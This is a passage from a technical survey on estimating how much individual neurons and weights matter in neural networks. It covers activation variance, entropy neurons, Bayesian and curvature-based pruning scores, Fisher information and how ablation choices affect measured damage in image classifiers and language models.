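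The bias towards easy features sometimes reverses. In pictures of single objects, colour was the easiest property to learn and shape the hardest, yet shape took up the most variance in residual networks, whose layers add their results to their inputs. In networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, the harder answer also took up slightly more variance. Simply raising the scores of low-variance signals therefore can't correct the bias.

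*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports the reverse case, where a signal accounts for much of the variance but accuracy barely depends on it. GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to complete sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob gave a book to" with the right name. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and found fifteen features that each responded mainly to one name and together explained 31% of the variance of the activations. After Munigety removed all fifteen, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences, compared with 100% before.

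Removing one of these features lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7, but the average lead was 3.7, so most of it remained. Each feature is also a combination of many activations, not a single neuron.

### Neurons that rarely fire

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.001. A neuron that outputs 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.25, about 250 times as high. But when the first neuron fires, its activation is about 32 standard deviations from its mean. Replacing its activation with the mean changes almost nothing on the other 999 inputs, but removes nearly all of the signal on the one where it fires.

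If this raises the loss on that input by 5, the network gives the right answer about 1/150 of the probability it did before. The average loss over all 1,000 inputs rises by only about 0.005. Low variance is therefore a fair guide to the neuron's effect on the average loss, but the average hides the large increase on that one input. The unit that responded to beds was a milder example. Finding such neurons requires measuring the loss separately for each class, or for the inputs on which the neuron fires.

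A neuron that rarely fires may never fire in a small dataset. Asiaee computed the scores for DeiT-Tiny from 1,024 images. If a neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing on each image, independently of the others, it has a 36% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. Its measured variance would then be zero, and ablating it would appear to do no harm on the same images.

A rarely active neuron can also have a high variance if its output is large enough when it fires. The very large activations found in some language models raise a similar problem.

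Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute yes-or-no answers, some of which were "yes" for half of the inputs and others for only 10%. The networks computed all the answers perfectly, but those that were rarely "yes" explained less of the variance in the last hidden layer. The researchers attribute this difference to common features having more influence on training and so being learned earlier. But some of it would appear even if the network represented both kinds of answer equally strongly, because a signal that is "yes" for a fraction p of inputs has variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a half and 0.09 for a tenth.

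Language models also seem to have neurons that matter mainly for rare words. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports how much ablating each neuron changed the loss on individual tokens in the Pythia models. During training, a small group of neurons emerged with unusually large effects on rare tokens, some making them more likely and others less likely. According to *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), rare tokens activate strongly influential neurons that common tokens don't, and these neurons are scattered through the layer. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) leaves out the very rarest tokens because their behaviour was inconsistent across analyses.

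A neuron that matters for rare tokens doesn't have to fire rarely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. One such neuron in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, and can do so whatever the text is about. Finding out whether a neuron has low variance because it fires rarely requires comparing that neuron's firing rate, variance and ablation effect.

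### Neurons that act through normalisation

Stolfo and colleagues also explained how entropy neurons work. These neurons are in the last layer of a language model. They have little direct influence on which token comes next, but they change the entropy of the model's predictions, and therefore its confidence.

The effect of entropy neurons depends on the last steps of the computation. In GPT-2, an operation called LayerNorm subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. The unembedding matrix, a table of weights, then turns the result into a score for each token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those. But their output also makes the residual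 stream larger, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

For example, suppose the rest of the residual stream has length 3 after its average is subtracted, and an entropy neuron adds a contribution of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then 5, so every score shrinks to three fifths of its former value. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 5, the difference becomes 3:

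| | Without the neuron's contribution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favoured token | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Loss if the favoured token is right | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Loss if the favoured token is wrong | 5.007 | 3.049 |

The neuron does not change which token the model favours. It raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is wrong, so it reduces the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 2% of such cases.

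To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues applied mean replacement to six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens of text. They measured the change in loss with and without LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect on loss, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They found similar entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

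Entropy neurons show a limitation of the corrected score, which assumes that the activation reaches the outputs through fixed weights. That is not true with LayerNorm. Multiplying an entropy neuron's outgoing weights by the unembedding matrix, with LayerNorm's divisor treated as fixed, gives a predicted effect on the logits that is close to zero, however much the activation varies. Using the size of the outgoing weights avoids this mistake, because entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large ones, but it doesn't show whether the neuron changes the choice of token or only the confidence.

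Defining importance as the rise in average loss can also understate what these neurons do. Removing one slightly lowers the loss when the model is right and raises it when the model is wrong, so the changes partly cancel. Stolfo and colleagues instead averaged the absolute change in loss, which counts increases and decreases alike.

Entropy neurons can have a large effect in particular situations. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100-token passage twice in a row, the model became much more confident during the repeat. They then kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first passage. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Limiting two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy.

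Later work gives entropy neurons a narrower role than their name might suggest. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. The two versions differ in confidence but have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference. But neurons with similar weights can still have different activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes entropy neurons as adjusting the final probabilities, which is different from working out how confident to be.

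*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons also discourage a model from copying its prompt. The prompts contradicted what the model had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their means, which had a real but small effect. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons have smaller outgoing weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights would miss them.

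*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest confirmation of the mechanism. Baroni and colleagues gradually replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a fixed number while training GPT-2 models a little further. The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium stood out as entropy neurons before and after. Replacing any of these neurons' activations with its mean raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. In a control model that kept LayerNorm, further training weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of these neurons' influence is only part of the reason.

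## What the variance of weights says about a neuron

Weight variance alone is a poor guide to a neuron's importance, whether it measures the spread of the neuron's weights, their change during training or the uncertainty about their values. Uncertainty has the clearest connection to the loss, but only relative to the size of the weight.

### The spread of a neuron's weights

Suppose a neuron has n incoming weights, and its inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance q. The variance of its weighted sum is then

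q‖w‖² = qn × (variance of the weights + square of their mean)

If the weights average zero, their variance determines how much the weighted sum varies, so it has the same weaknesses as activation variance, including the dependence on an arbitrary scale. Otherwise, the variance can completely fail to reflect the neuron's effect. For example, four incoming weights of 0.5 have zero variance, but the neuron still computes half the sum of its inputs, and the next layer may depend on that value.

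Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, treat spread as a reason to trust a weight less. They argue that when the weights attached to one input of a layer vary widely, the size of each is a less reliable guide to its importance. Their score for a weight is

|weight| × (variance of its input)^¼ / (variance of all the weights on that input)^(α/2)

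where α sets how strongly the spread counts. After removing the lowest-scoring weights, they rescale the rest to restore their overall size. With half the weights removed, perplexity was lower than for Wanda with the same rescaling in all nine language models they tried. The improvement was between 0.01 and 0.52 in eight of them, and in LLaMA-3 70B perplexity fell from 6.83 to 5.18. However, the score also treats activations differently from Wanda's, so the spread may not be what helped. When they removed two of every four weights, perplexity in LLaMA-3 8B rose from 15.53 to 16.40.

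### How far the weights moved in training

Meyes and colleagues found that the change in a neuron's incoming weights predicts its importance, at least in the first layer of a small network. They trained a digit classifier to 94.6% accuracy, then ablated its 20 first-layer neurons one at a time by setting each neuron's 784 incoming weights to zero. This fixes the neuron's activation at zero because the network has no biases. Ablating unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while ablating unit 6 lowered it by 1.4.

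They then used a Mann-Whitney U test to compare each neuron's weights after training with its random initial weights. This test ranks the values from both sets together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution, so a small p-value is evidence that the weights changed. The weights of four neurons, including unit 6, had not changed significantly, and ablating any of them did little harm.

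To check that this didn't depend on one random start, they trained 20 more networks and compared the p-value with the loss of accuracy for all 400 first-layer neurons. In general, the more a neuron's weights had changed, the more accuracy fell without it. For each network, they also calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how well the points fit a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only ranks. All the coefficients followed the trend except two of Pearson's.

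So neurons whose weights barely changed had probably learned little. But a score based on the p-value would miss many kinds of change. If the weights were spread evenly around zero and training doubled them all, neither list would tend to rank higher, and the test would detect almost no difference. It would also detect no difference if training rearranged the same 784 values among the pixels, although the neuron would then respond to quite different images.

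Ablating neurons by fixing their activations at zero may also have strengthened the correlation. The test is most sensitive to an overall shift in the weights. Pixel values in the original digit images are zero or positive, so an upward shift would raise the neuron's average activation. Zero ablation removes this average as well as the variation around it. Replacing the activation with its mean might have given a weaker correlation.

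Measuring the distance each weight moved would avoid the problems with the test, but a neuron's weights can move far without the neuron being important. When gradient noise drives a neuron's weights to zero, they may move a long way and leave the neuron with no effect. Two neurons that become copies of each other can also change a lot while each remains dispensable. A neuron's incoming weights also don't show what the next layer does with its activation.

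Scores from different layers are hard to compare too. A second-layer neuron in this network has only 20 incoming weights, so the same shift gives a much larger p-value than it would with 784. Layers can also differ greatly in importance. In VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of feature maps with similar weights, and the damage was far greater in two of the deeper layers than elsewhere. Even there, after they had removed about 80% of one layer's feature maps in stages, retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points of the original. (They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.)

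Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of neurons from the small network, and found that this could do more damage than the two separate removals combined. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had still recognised when either unit was removed alone. Gains could also exceed the sum. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 for removing them separately.

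They took the extra damage as a sign of redundancy, with each neuron able to compensate for the loss of the other, like h₁ and h₂ in the toy network. But unrelated neurons can produce the same effect. If the right answer leads by 1.5 and two neurons each add 1 to that lead, removing either one leaves the right answer ahead but removing both does not, even if the neurons respond to different parts of the image.

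### Uncertainty about each weight

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, although many other values might fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead. Training starts with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing any data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The exact posterior is too complicated to compute, so *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

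Each training step draws the weights at random from these distributions, then adjusts μ and σ to reduce

average total loss with random weights + KL divergence from the prior

The KL divergence becomes large when σ is very small, so training makes a weight precise only if noise in that weight would raise the loss enough to outweigh the increase in KL divergence.

After training, one can rank the weights by their signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ, and set those with the lowest ratios to zero. Removing 75% of the weights this way from a handwritten-digit classifier with 2.4 million weights left its test error at 1.24%. Removing 95% raised the error to 1.29%, and removing 98% raised it to 1.39%, only 15 more mistakes on 10,000 images than the full network made.

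Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, derived nearly the same score from dropout. In their version, training multiplies each weight by random noise with mean 1 and variance α. The weight's standard deviation is √α times its size, so α = σ²/μ², the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio. They learned a separate α for each weight during training and removed weights with ln α above 3, equivalent to a signal-to-noise ratio below about 0.22.

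| Network | Error before | Error after | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, digits | 1.64% | 1.92% | 68-fold |
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.80% | 0.75% | 280-fold |
| VGG-like, small photographs | 7.3% | 7.3% | 48-fold |

When the training images had random labels, the method removed every weight, whereas networks with ordinary dropout memorised the labels. Such data contain nothing general to learn, so removing every weight seems right. But when training started from a network that had already memorised the labels, the method could keep them.

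These results come from small networks, and the advantage became much less consistent in larger ones. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran more than 4,000 experiments on a translation model and on ResNet-50, an image classifier. In the translation model, removing the smallest weights during training (magnitude pruning) worked better than variational dropout when at least 80% of weights were removed. In ResNet-50, the two methods were comparable at most sparsity levels, and variational dropout was best at the highest levels. Magnitude pruning also trained the translation model 1.65 times as fast.

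Other researchers have kept using the ratio. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* reports that pruning by this ratio works better than magnitude pruning when neither network is retrained. *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses it to find weights that the current task doesn't need, so that later tasks can use them. The share of weights that can be removed varies a lot, even on similar problems. In *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale* (2020), a digit classifier's accuracy began to fall after about 60% of the weights were removed, rather than 95%.

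### The connection to Optimal Brain Damage

The signal-to-noise ratio is closely related to an older pruning score that doesn't involve probability distributions. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla estimated the cost of setting a weight w to zero with the same second-order approximation as for activations. With slope g and curvature h, it gives

ΔL ≈ −gw + ½hw²

Once training has converged, the gradient g is close to zero, so the score is approximately ½hw². A weight of 3 with a curvature h of 0.01 scores 0.045, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 2 scores 0.25. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, even though its higher score means it matters more.

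Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten zip codes. Removing the lowest-scoring weights first raised the loss much less than removing the smallest weights first. The sum of the removed weights' scores predicted the rise in loss well until about 30% of the weights were gone. After that, the loss was higher than predicted, partly because the sum leaves out interactions between weights.

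To connect this score to uncertainty, suppose that L is the average over N examples of −ln(probability of the right answer), and that the prior is flat. The posterior probability of a weight is then proportional to e^(−NL(w)). Close to the minimum, at μ, the loss is approximately L(μ) + ½h(w − μ)², so the posterior is proportional to

e^(−½Nh(w − μ)²)

This is a normal distribution with variance σ² = 1/(Nh). It follows that

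(μ/σ)² = Nhμ² = 2N × ½hμ²

Since 2N is the same for every weight, the two scores give the same ranking. Uncertainty provides the curvature, but one still needs the size of the weight, as two weights in a network trained on 60,000 examples show:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 0.001 | 1 |
| Curvature h | 10 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.0013 | 0.13 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.77 | 7.7 |
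| Estimated rise in loss if removed | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

B is 100 times as uncertain as A, but removing it does 100 times as much damage. Ranking by uncertainty alone would remove B first. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) ranks by variance alone to prune the small sets of extra weights trained to adapt a language model. Removing the most uncertain 10% of these weights made the model's confidence more accurate without reducing its accuracy. But 10% is light pruning, and even a rough ranking might be good enough for that.

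Some authors think a large σ should sometimes be a reason to keep a weight. *Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling* (2025) tries a "signal-plus-noise" score that keeps weights with a large mean and a large variance. A weight with μ = σ = 1 and another with μ = σ = 0.01 have the same signal-to-noise ratio, so the calculation above predicts equal damage, but the signal-plus-noise score is higher for the first. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) also criticises the ratio and reports better pruning with a score called "signal-plus-robustness".

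*Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (Dhahri, Immer and colleagues, 2024) tested the squared ratio as a score, dividing the squared weight by its posterior variance, with the effect of the prior included. The paper compared this score with the size of the weight in an image classifier, after ordinary training and after training that learned separate penalty strengths for different weights or groups of weights. The learned penalties shrink unnecessary weights.

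| Weights removed | Ordinary training, size | Ordinary training, squared ratio | Learned penalties, size | Learned penalties, squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.2% | 88.1% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| 90% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 32.9% | 37.5% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 16.1% | 17.3% | 41.8% | 66.3% |

The ratio helps when few weights remain, but the training method matters much more. With 95% of the weights removed, learned penalties raise accuracy by about 50 points with either score, while the ratio adds 5 or 8 points.

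The result σ² = 1/(Nh) also depends on keeping the other weights fixed. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights are 1. Setting w₁ to zero raises the loss by 0.5 if w₂ stays at 1, but leaves it unchanged if w₂ can move to 2. The data therefore determine w₁ quite precisely when w₂ is fixed, but w₁ could be anything if w₂ can adjust. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, account for such adjustments by using the curvature for every pair of weights. They found that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage "often remove the wrong weights". Because their method changes the other weights, it is better suited to making a network smaller than to measuring importance.

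### Fisher information and information in the weights

Curvature is expensive to compute in a large network, so people often estimate it from gradients. If g is now the gradient of the loss on a single example with respect to one weight, the weight's Fisher information is the average squared gradient:

F = E[g²]

F is computed using inputs from the data and answers drawn at random from the network's own predictions. Achille, Paolini and Soatto explain in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) that F is close to the curvature if the network predicts almost all of its training examples correctly.

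In the earlier example with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)², the two gradients at w = 2 cancel, but their mean square is 1, the same as the curvature. The noise in the gradient completely hides the signal, but its size still indicates how much the weight matters. The exact match depends on the right answers being 1 and 3; with answers of 1.9 and 2.1, the mean square would be 0.01 and the curvature still 1. Drawing the answers from the network's predictions removes this dependence. For squared error, the implied prediction is a normal distribution with variance 1 around w, so F is 1 in both cases.

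Like uncertainty, Fisher information doesn't include the size of the weight. *Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021) found that only a limited number of weights could be removed using Fisher information alone, because many of its values were close to zero. Combining Fisher information with weight size allowed up to 60% of the weights to be removed.

Achille and colleagues use the same quantities to define how much information a network's weights contain. Their idea is that a weight contains little information about the task if one can add a lot of noise to it without harm. They choose the noise to minimise

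average loss with noisy weights + β × KL divergence from a reference distribution

The KL divergence here is the information in the weights, roughly the number of bits needed to store them as precisely as the task requires. A larger β leads to fewer bits but a higher loss. If the reference distribution is very wide, the best noise for a single weight has variance β/h. With β = 1/N, this is the Bayesian variance again. Achille and colleagues warn against confusing their noise, which is only a device for measuring information, with a Bayesian posterior or with gradient noise.

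Halving the noise that a weight tolerates adds about one bit to the information in the weights. By this measure, weight A in the table above contains 6.6 bits more than weight B, although removing A does a hundredth as much damage. The two measures differ because information in the weights depends on sensitivity to small changes, whereas removing a weight moves it all the way to zero.

This approach also suggests how to choose the noise level for mutual information between inputs and activations. Achille and colleagues define "effective information" as the information the activations still carry about the input after adding the tolerated noise to the weights. They apply it to layers, but it has attractive properties for single neurons too. With a very wide reference distribution, rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its activation and the noise by the same factor, so the effective information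 stays the same. The toy network's idle neuron, h₃, has no effective information, because its incoming weights don't affect the loss and can tolerate unlimited noise. But h₁ and its copy h₂ would each score highly, so redundancy remains a problem.

### From single weights to a neuron

Removing most of a network's weights doesn't necessarily remove any neurons. The digit classifier in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* had 2,400 hidden neurons. Removing 95% of its weights left 120,000, an average of about 50 per hidden neuron.

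A natural score for a whole neuron is the sum of its weights' scores. Dhahri and colleagues use such sums to remove whole rows or columns of a weight table. For outgoing weights, the sum can have a clear meaning. If the loss has the same curvature k in every direction of y, adding up ½hw² over the outgoing weights gives

½k‖v‖² [ Var(h) + m² ]

where h inside the brackets is the neuron's activation and m its mean. This is the estimated cost of setting the neuron to zero, which can be much higher than the cost of mean replacement.

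Adding up the scores of a neuron's incoming weights can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing them together. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are always equal, with weights 1 and −1. The weighted inputs cancel, so removing both weights changes nothing, but each weight has a positive score because removing it alone would disrupt the cancellation. If both weights are 1 instead, the effect of removing them together is twice the sum of their scores.

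Uncertainty has a similar problem, because a neuron's weighted sum can be much more certain than any of its weights. Suppose a neuron has 784 incoming weights, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, low enough that a pruning method might remove them all. If the weights have the same positive mean and independent uncertainties with standard deviation σ, and every input is 1, the weighted sum has a mean of 784 × 0.5σ = 392σ and a standard deviation of √784 × σ = 28σ. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 392σ / 28σ = 14.

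### Large weights that do harm

In a language model, even a large connection may be useless or harmful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its weight matrices together to get "virtual weights", which each measure the direct effect of one component on another, such as the effect of the current token on the score of a possible next token. They replaced the hidden neurons with 4,096 features from a second network trained to imitate that part of the model, which gave 331 million virtual weights.

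The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight worsens every prediction it affects. Such interference weights can arise because thousands of tokens and features must share a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight independently and simply reduce the harmful ones.

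Turner and colleagues measured the "helpfulness" of a virtual weight as the average rise in loss when they removed it. Because this is slow, they also used Fisher information to estimate how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that affects the score of one token, this "effectiveness" is

½w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the component the weight comes from and p is the probability the model gives to that token. The expression has the same form as ½hw² in Optimal Brain Damage. A large weight can therefore have little effect if the token it favours is almost never plausible when s is large. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

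Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes. In some cases the largest weights were useful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights favoured parts of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to which weights were helpful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, while removing the same share by size raised it much more.

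In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness. These figures don't apply directly to a neuron's weights, because a virtual weight is a product of several tables and changing a single parameter wouldn't remove it. But they show that the size or spread of a component's connections can be misleading without data on when the component is active and which outputs are plausible then.

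## How removing neurons measures importance in image classifiers

Removing one neuron from an image classifier usually reduces overall accuracy very little, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on one kind of image. The measured drop also depends on what replaces the neuron's activation and on which other neurons have been removed. How much a neuron's activation varies somewhat predicts this drop within a single layer, but predicts it poorly across a whole network.

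### The steps of an ablation study

An ablation study involves choosing which unit to ablate, what value replaces its activation, which images to use (usually ones that the network did not see in training) and which outcome to measure, such as the loss, overall accuracy or accuracy on each class.

Accuracy is a coarse measure of damage. On 10,000 test images it can't change by less than 0.01 percentage points, and a removal that shifts every probability without changing any answer scores zero. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* ranks individual weights by the accuracy lost when each one is set to zero. At most about 25% of the tenth of weights whose removal lowered accuracy most were also in the largest tenth, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. But removing a single weight rarely changes an answer, so the ranking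 by lost accuracy probably contained many ties and near-ties, which would lower the overlap even if size were a good guide to importance.

The large weights looked more important by other measures. Some ways of perturbing the largest 10% of weights together lowered accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for random weights. After the researchers removed that 10% and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below the original. This lasting loss came from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%.

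Researchers can remove each neuron separately from the intact network, or remove neurons one after another without putting any back. The second method, cumulative ablation, gives a curve of accuracy against the number of neurons removed. Morcos and colleagues drew such curves for ten random orders of removal and measured the area under them, which is larger when the network stays accurate as neurons are removed.

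Cumulative ablation can also test whether a score tracks importance. If it does, removing the lowest-scoring neurons first should do less damage than removing neurons at random, and removing the highest-scoring first should do more. Amjad, Liu and Geiger relied on this method in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018) because most networks have so many spare neurons that removing one often has almost no effect.

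### What to put in the neuron's place

The first toy network shows how much the replacement value can matter. Its output is y = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5, where h₁ and its copy h₂ are both 2 on the two "yes" inputs and 0 on the two "no" inputs. The original loss is 0.140.

| Replacement for h₁ | Loss | Rise in loss | Wrong answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.527 | 0.386 | 2 |
| The mean, 1 | 0.338 | 0.198 | 0 |
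| The activation on a random input (0 or 2) | 0.432 | 0.292 | 1 on average |
| The best constant, 1.5 | 0.313 | 0.173 | 0 |

The replacement in every row removes all the information h₁ carries about the input, yet the largest rise in loss is more than twice the smallest. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, attribute such differences to what they call spoofing, in which a replacement also inserts false information. In the toy network, h₁ = 0 signals that x₁ = 0, so setting h₁ to zero contradicts h₂ on both "yes" inputs.

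They recommend the constant that gives the lowest loss, because no other replacement that ignores the input can do better. A randomly chosen replacement gives the average of the losses for the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. In the table, the loss of 0.432 is the average of 0.527 for h₁ = 0 and 0.338 for h₁ = 2. Any loss above this minimum therefore comes from the inserted value and not from the lost information.

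There is no formula for the best constant in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences with the right name, and compared the ablated model's predictions with the original model's. For the median component, replacement with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacement with zero, 18% as much as with a value from another input, and 33% as much as with the mean. By this measure, about two thirds of the damage from mean replacement was spoofing. But their components were attention heads and whole blocks of hidden neurons, so the share could be quite different for a single neuron.

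Image classifiers have given less consistent results. Morcos and colleagues compared replacing neurons' activations with zero and replacing them with their mean, in convolutional networks that classify small photographs from CIFAR-10. As they removed more neurons, using the mean did more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. The greater damage is surprising because the mean minimises the squared error in the next layer's input.

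This may be because many ReLU units are off for most images. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Replacing its output with the mean gives an average squared error of 9, compared with 10 for zero, so the mean is only slightly better by that measure. But zero matches the unit's real output on 90% of the images, while the mean never does. When many such units are fixed at their means, the next layer receives weak activity from all of them at once, which may never happen with real images.

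Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result in general. In fully connected ReLU networks trained with dropout, setting neurons to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean, and the differences were large in the second hidden layer. This makes sense because dropout trains a network to work with some neurons at zero. In networks trained with weight decay, using the mean sometimes did less damage. The order in which they removed the neurons also affected the comparison.

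Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a neuron's activation with a different constant, its most common activation, which they call its peak. For a ReLU neuron that is usually off, the peak is zero, so their reasoning offers some support for Morcos and colleagues' choice of zero. They removed a random half of the attention neurons from a vision transformer, which lowered its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 80.3% to 47.7% with the peak and 48.6% with either the mean or zero. The differences between the three constants are well within the variation between runs. Most attention neurons have activations centred on zero, so the three constants are often nearly the same number. Using activations from images of random pixels instead did more damage, lowering accuracy to 39.3%.

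### Damage from shifted statistics

Some of the damage from ablation may have little to do with what the removed parts computed. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each weighted sum x inside the network:

z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x over the current batch, and γ and β are learned. After training, the network uses stored averages of μ and σ. Removing part of the network then makes x vary less, but the formula still divides by the old σ, so the result and everything computed from it vary too little.

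*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) showed that this effect builds up with depth. If each layer passes on 90% of the variance it should, only 7% is left after 25 layers. When they removed the smallest 90% of the weights from ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the pruned network put over 99.4% of the test images in the same class.

They then ran 6,400 training images through each pruned network and recalculated μ and σ, without changing the remaining weights. The last column of the table gives the share of the lost accuracy that the recalculation restored.

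| Network | Weights removed | Original accuracy | After removal | After recalculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 80% | 91.6% | 54.0% | 78.5% | 65% |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 91.6% | 11.8% | 49.2% | 47% |
| MobileNet | 60% | 72.0% | 41.9% | 67.8% | 86% |
| MobileNet | 70% | 72.0% | 6.8% | 61.5% | 84% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 72.0% | 0.1% | 43.4% | 60% |

In ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, removing 80% of the weights reduced accuracy to 4.1%, and recalculating the statistics raised it to 78.9%. In most of these cases, outdated statistics caused over half of the damage, although their share was smaller at the heaviest pruning.

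These experiments removed most of the weights throughout a network. Removing one feature map out of hundreds would shift the statistics far less, so the percentages don't carry over to single neurons, but long cumulative ablations may well have the same problem. If a layer's activations are uncorrelated, removing the neurons with the highest corrected scores (variance times squared outgoing weight) shifts σ most. In a network with batch normalisation, such a score could therefore predict damage partly because removal makes the stored statistics wrong, which recomputing them on a few thousand images would fix.

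Mean replacement prevents the shift in μ, but no constant can prevent the shift in σ. Taking the value from another input preserves the neuron's own variance but causes more spoofing. Damage from outdated statistics still counts toward importance as defined here, because the definition holds everything else in the network fixed. But such damage doesn't show that the network has lost the ability to recognise something.

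### Memorising networks and selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues first used ablation to compare whole networks. They gave some of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. They expected memorisation to use up more of a network's capacity, so that removing a random unit would be more likely to disrupt what the network had learned. They tested this in a classifier of handwritten digits and in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, measuring accuracy on the training images because random labels don't generalise. The networks that had memorised labels lost accuracy much faster as more units were removed.

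The same was true of networks trained only on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. One can therefore use the training images alone to estimate how well a network will generalise, at least on this dataset.

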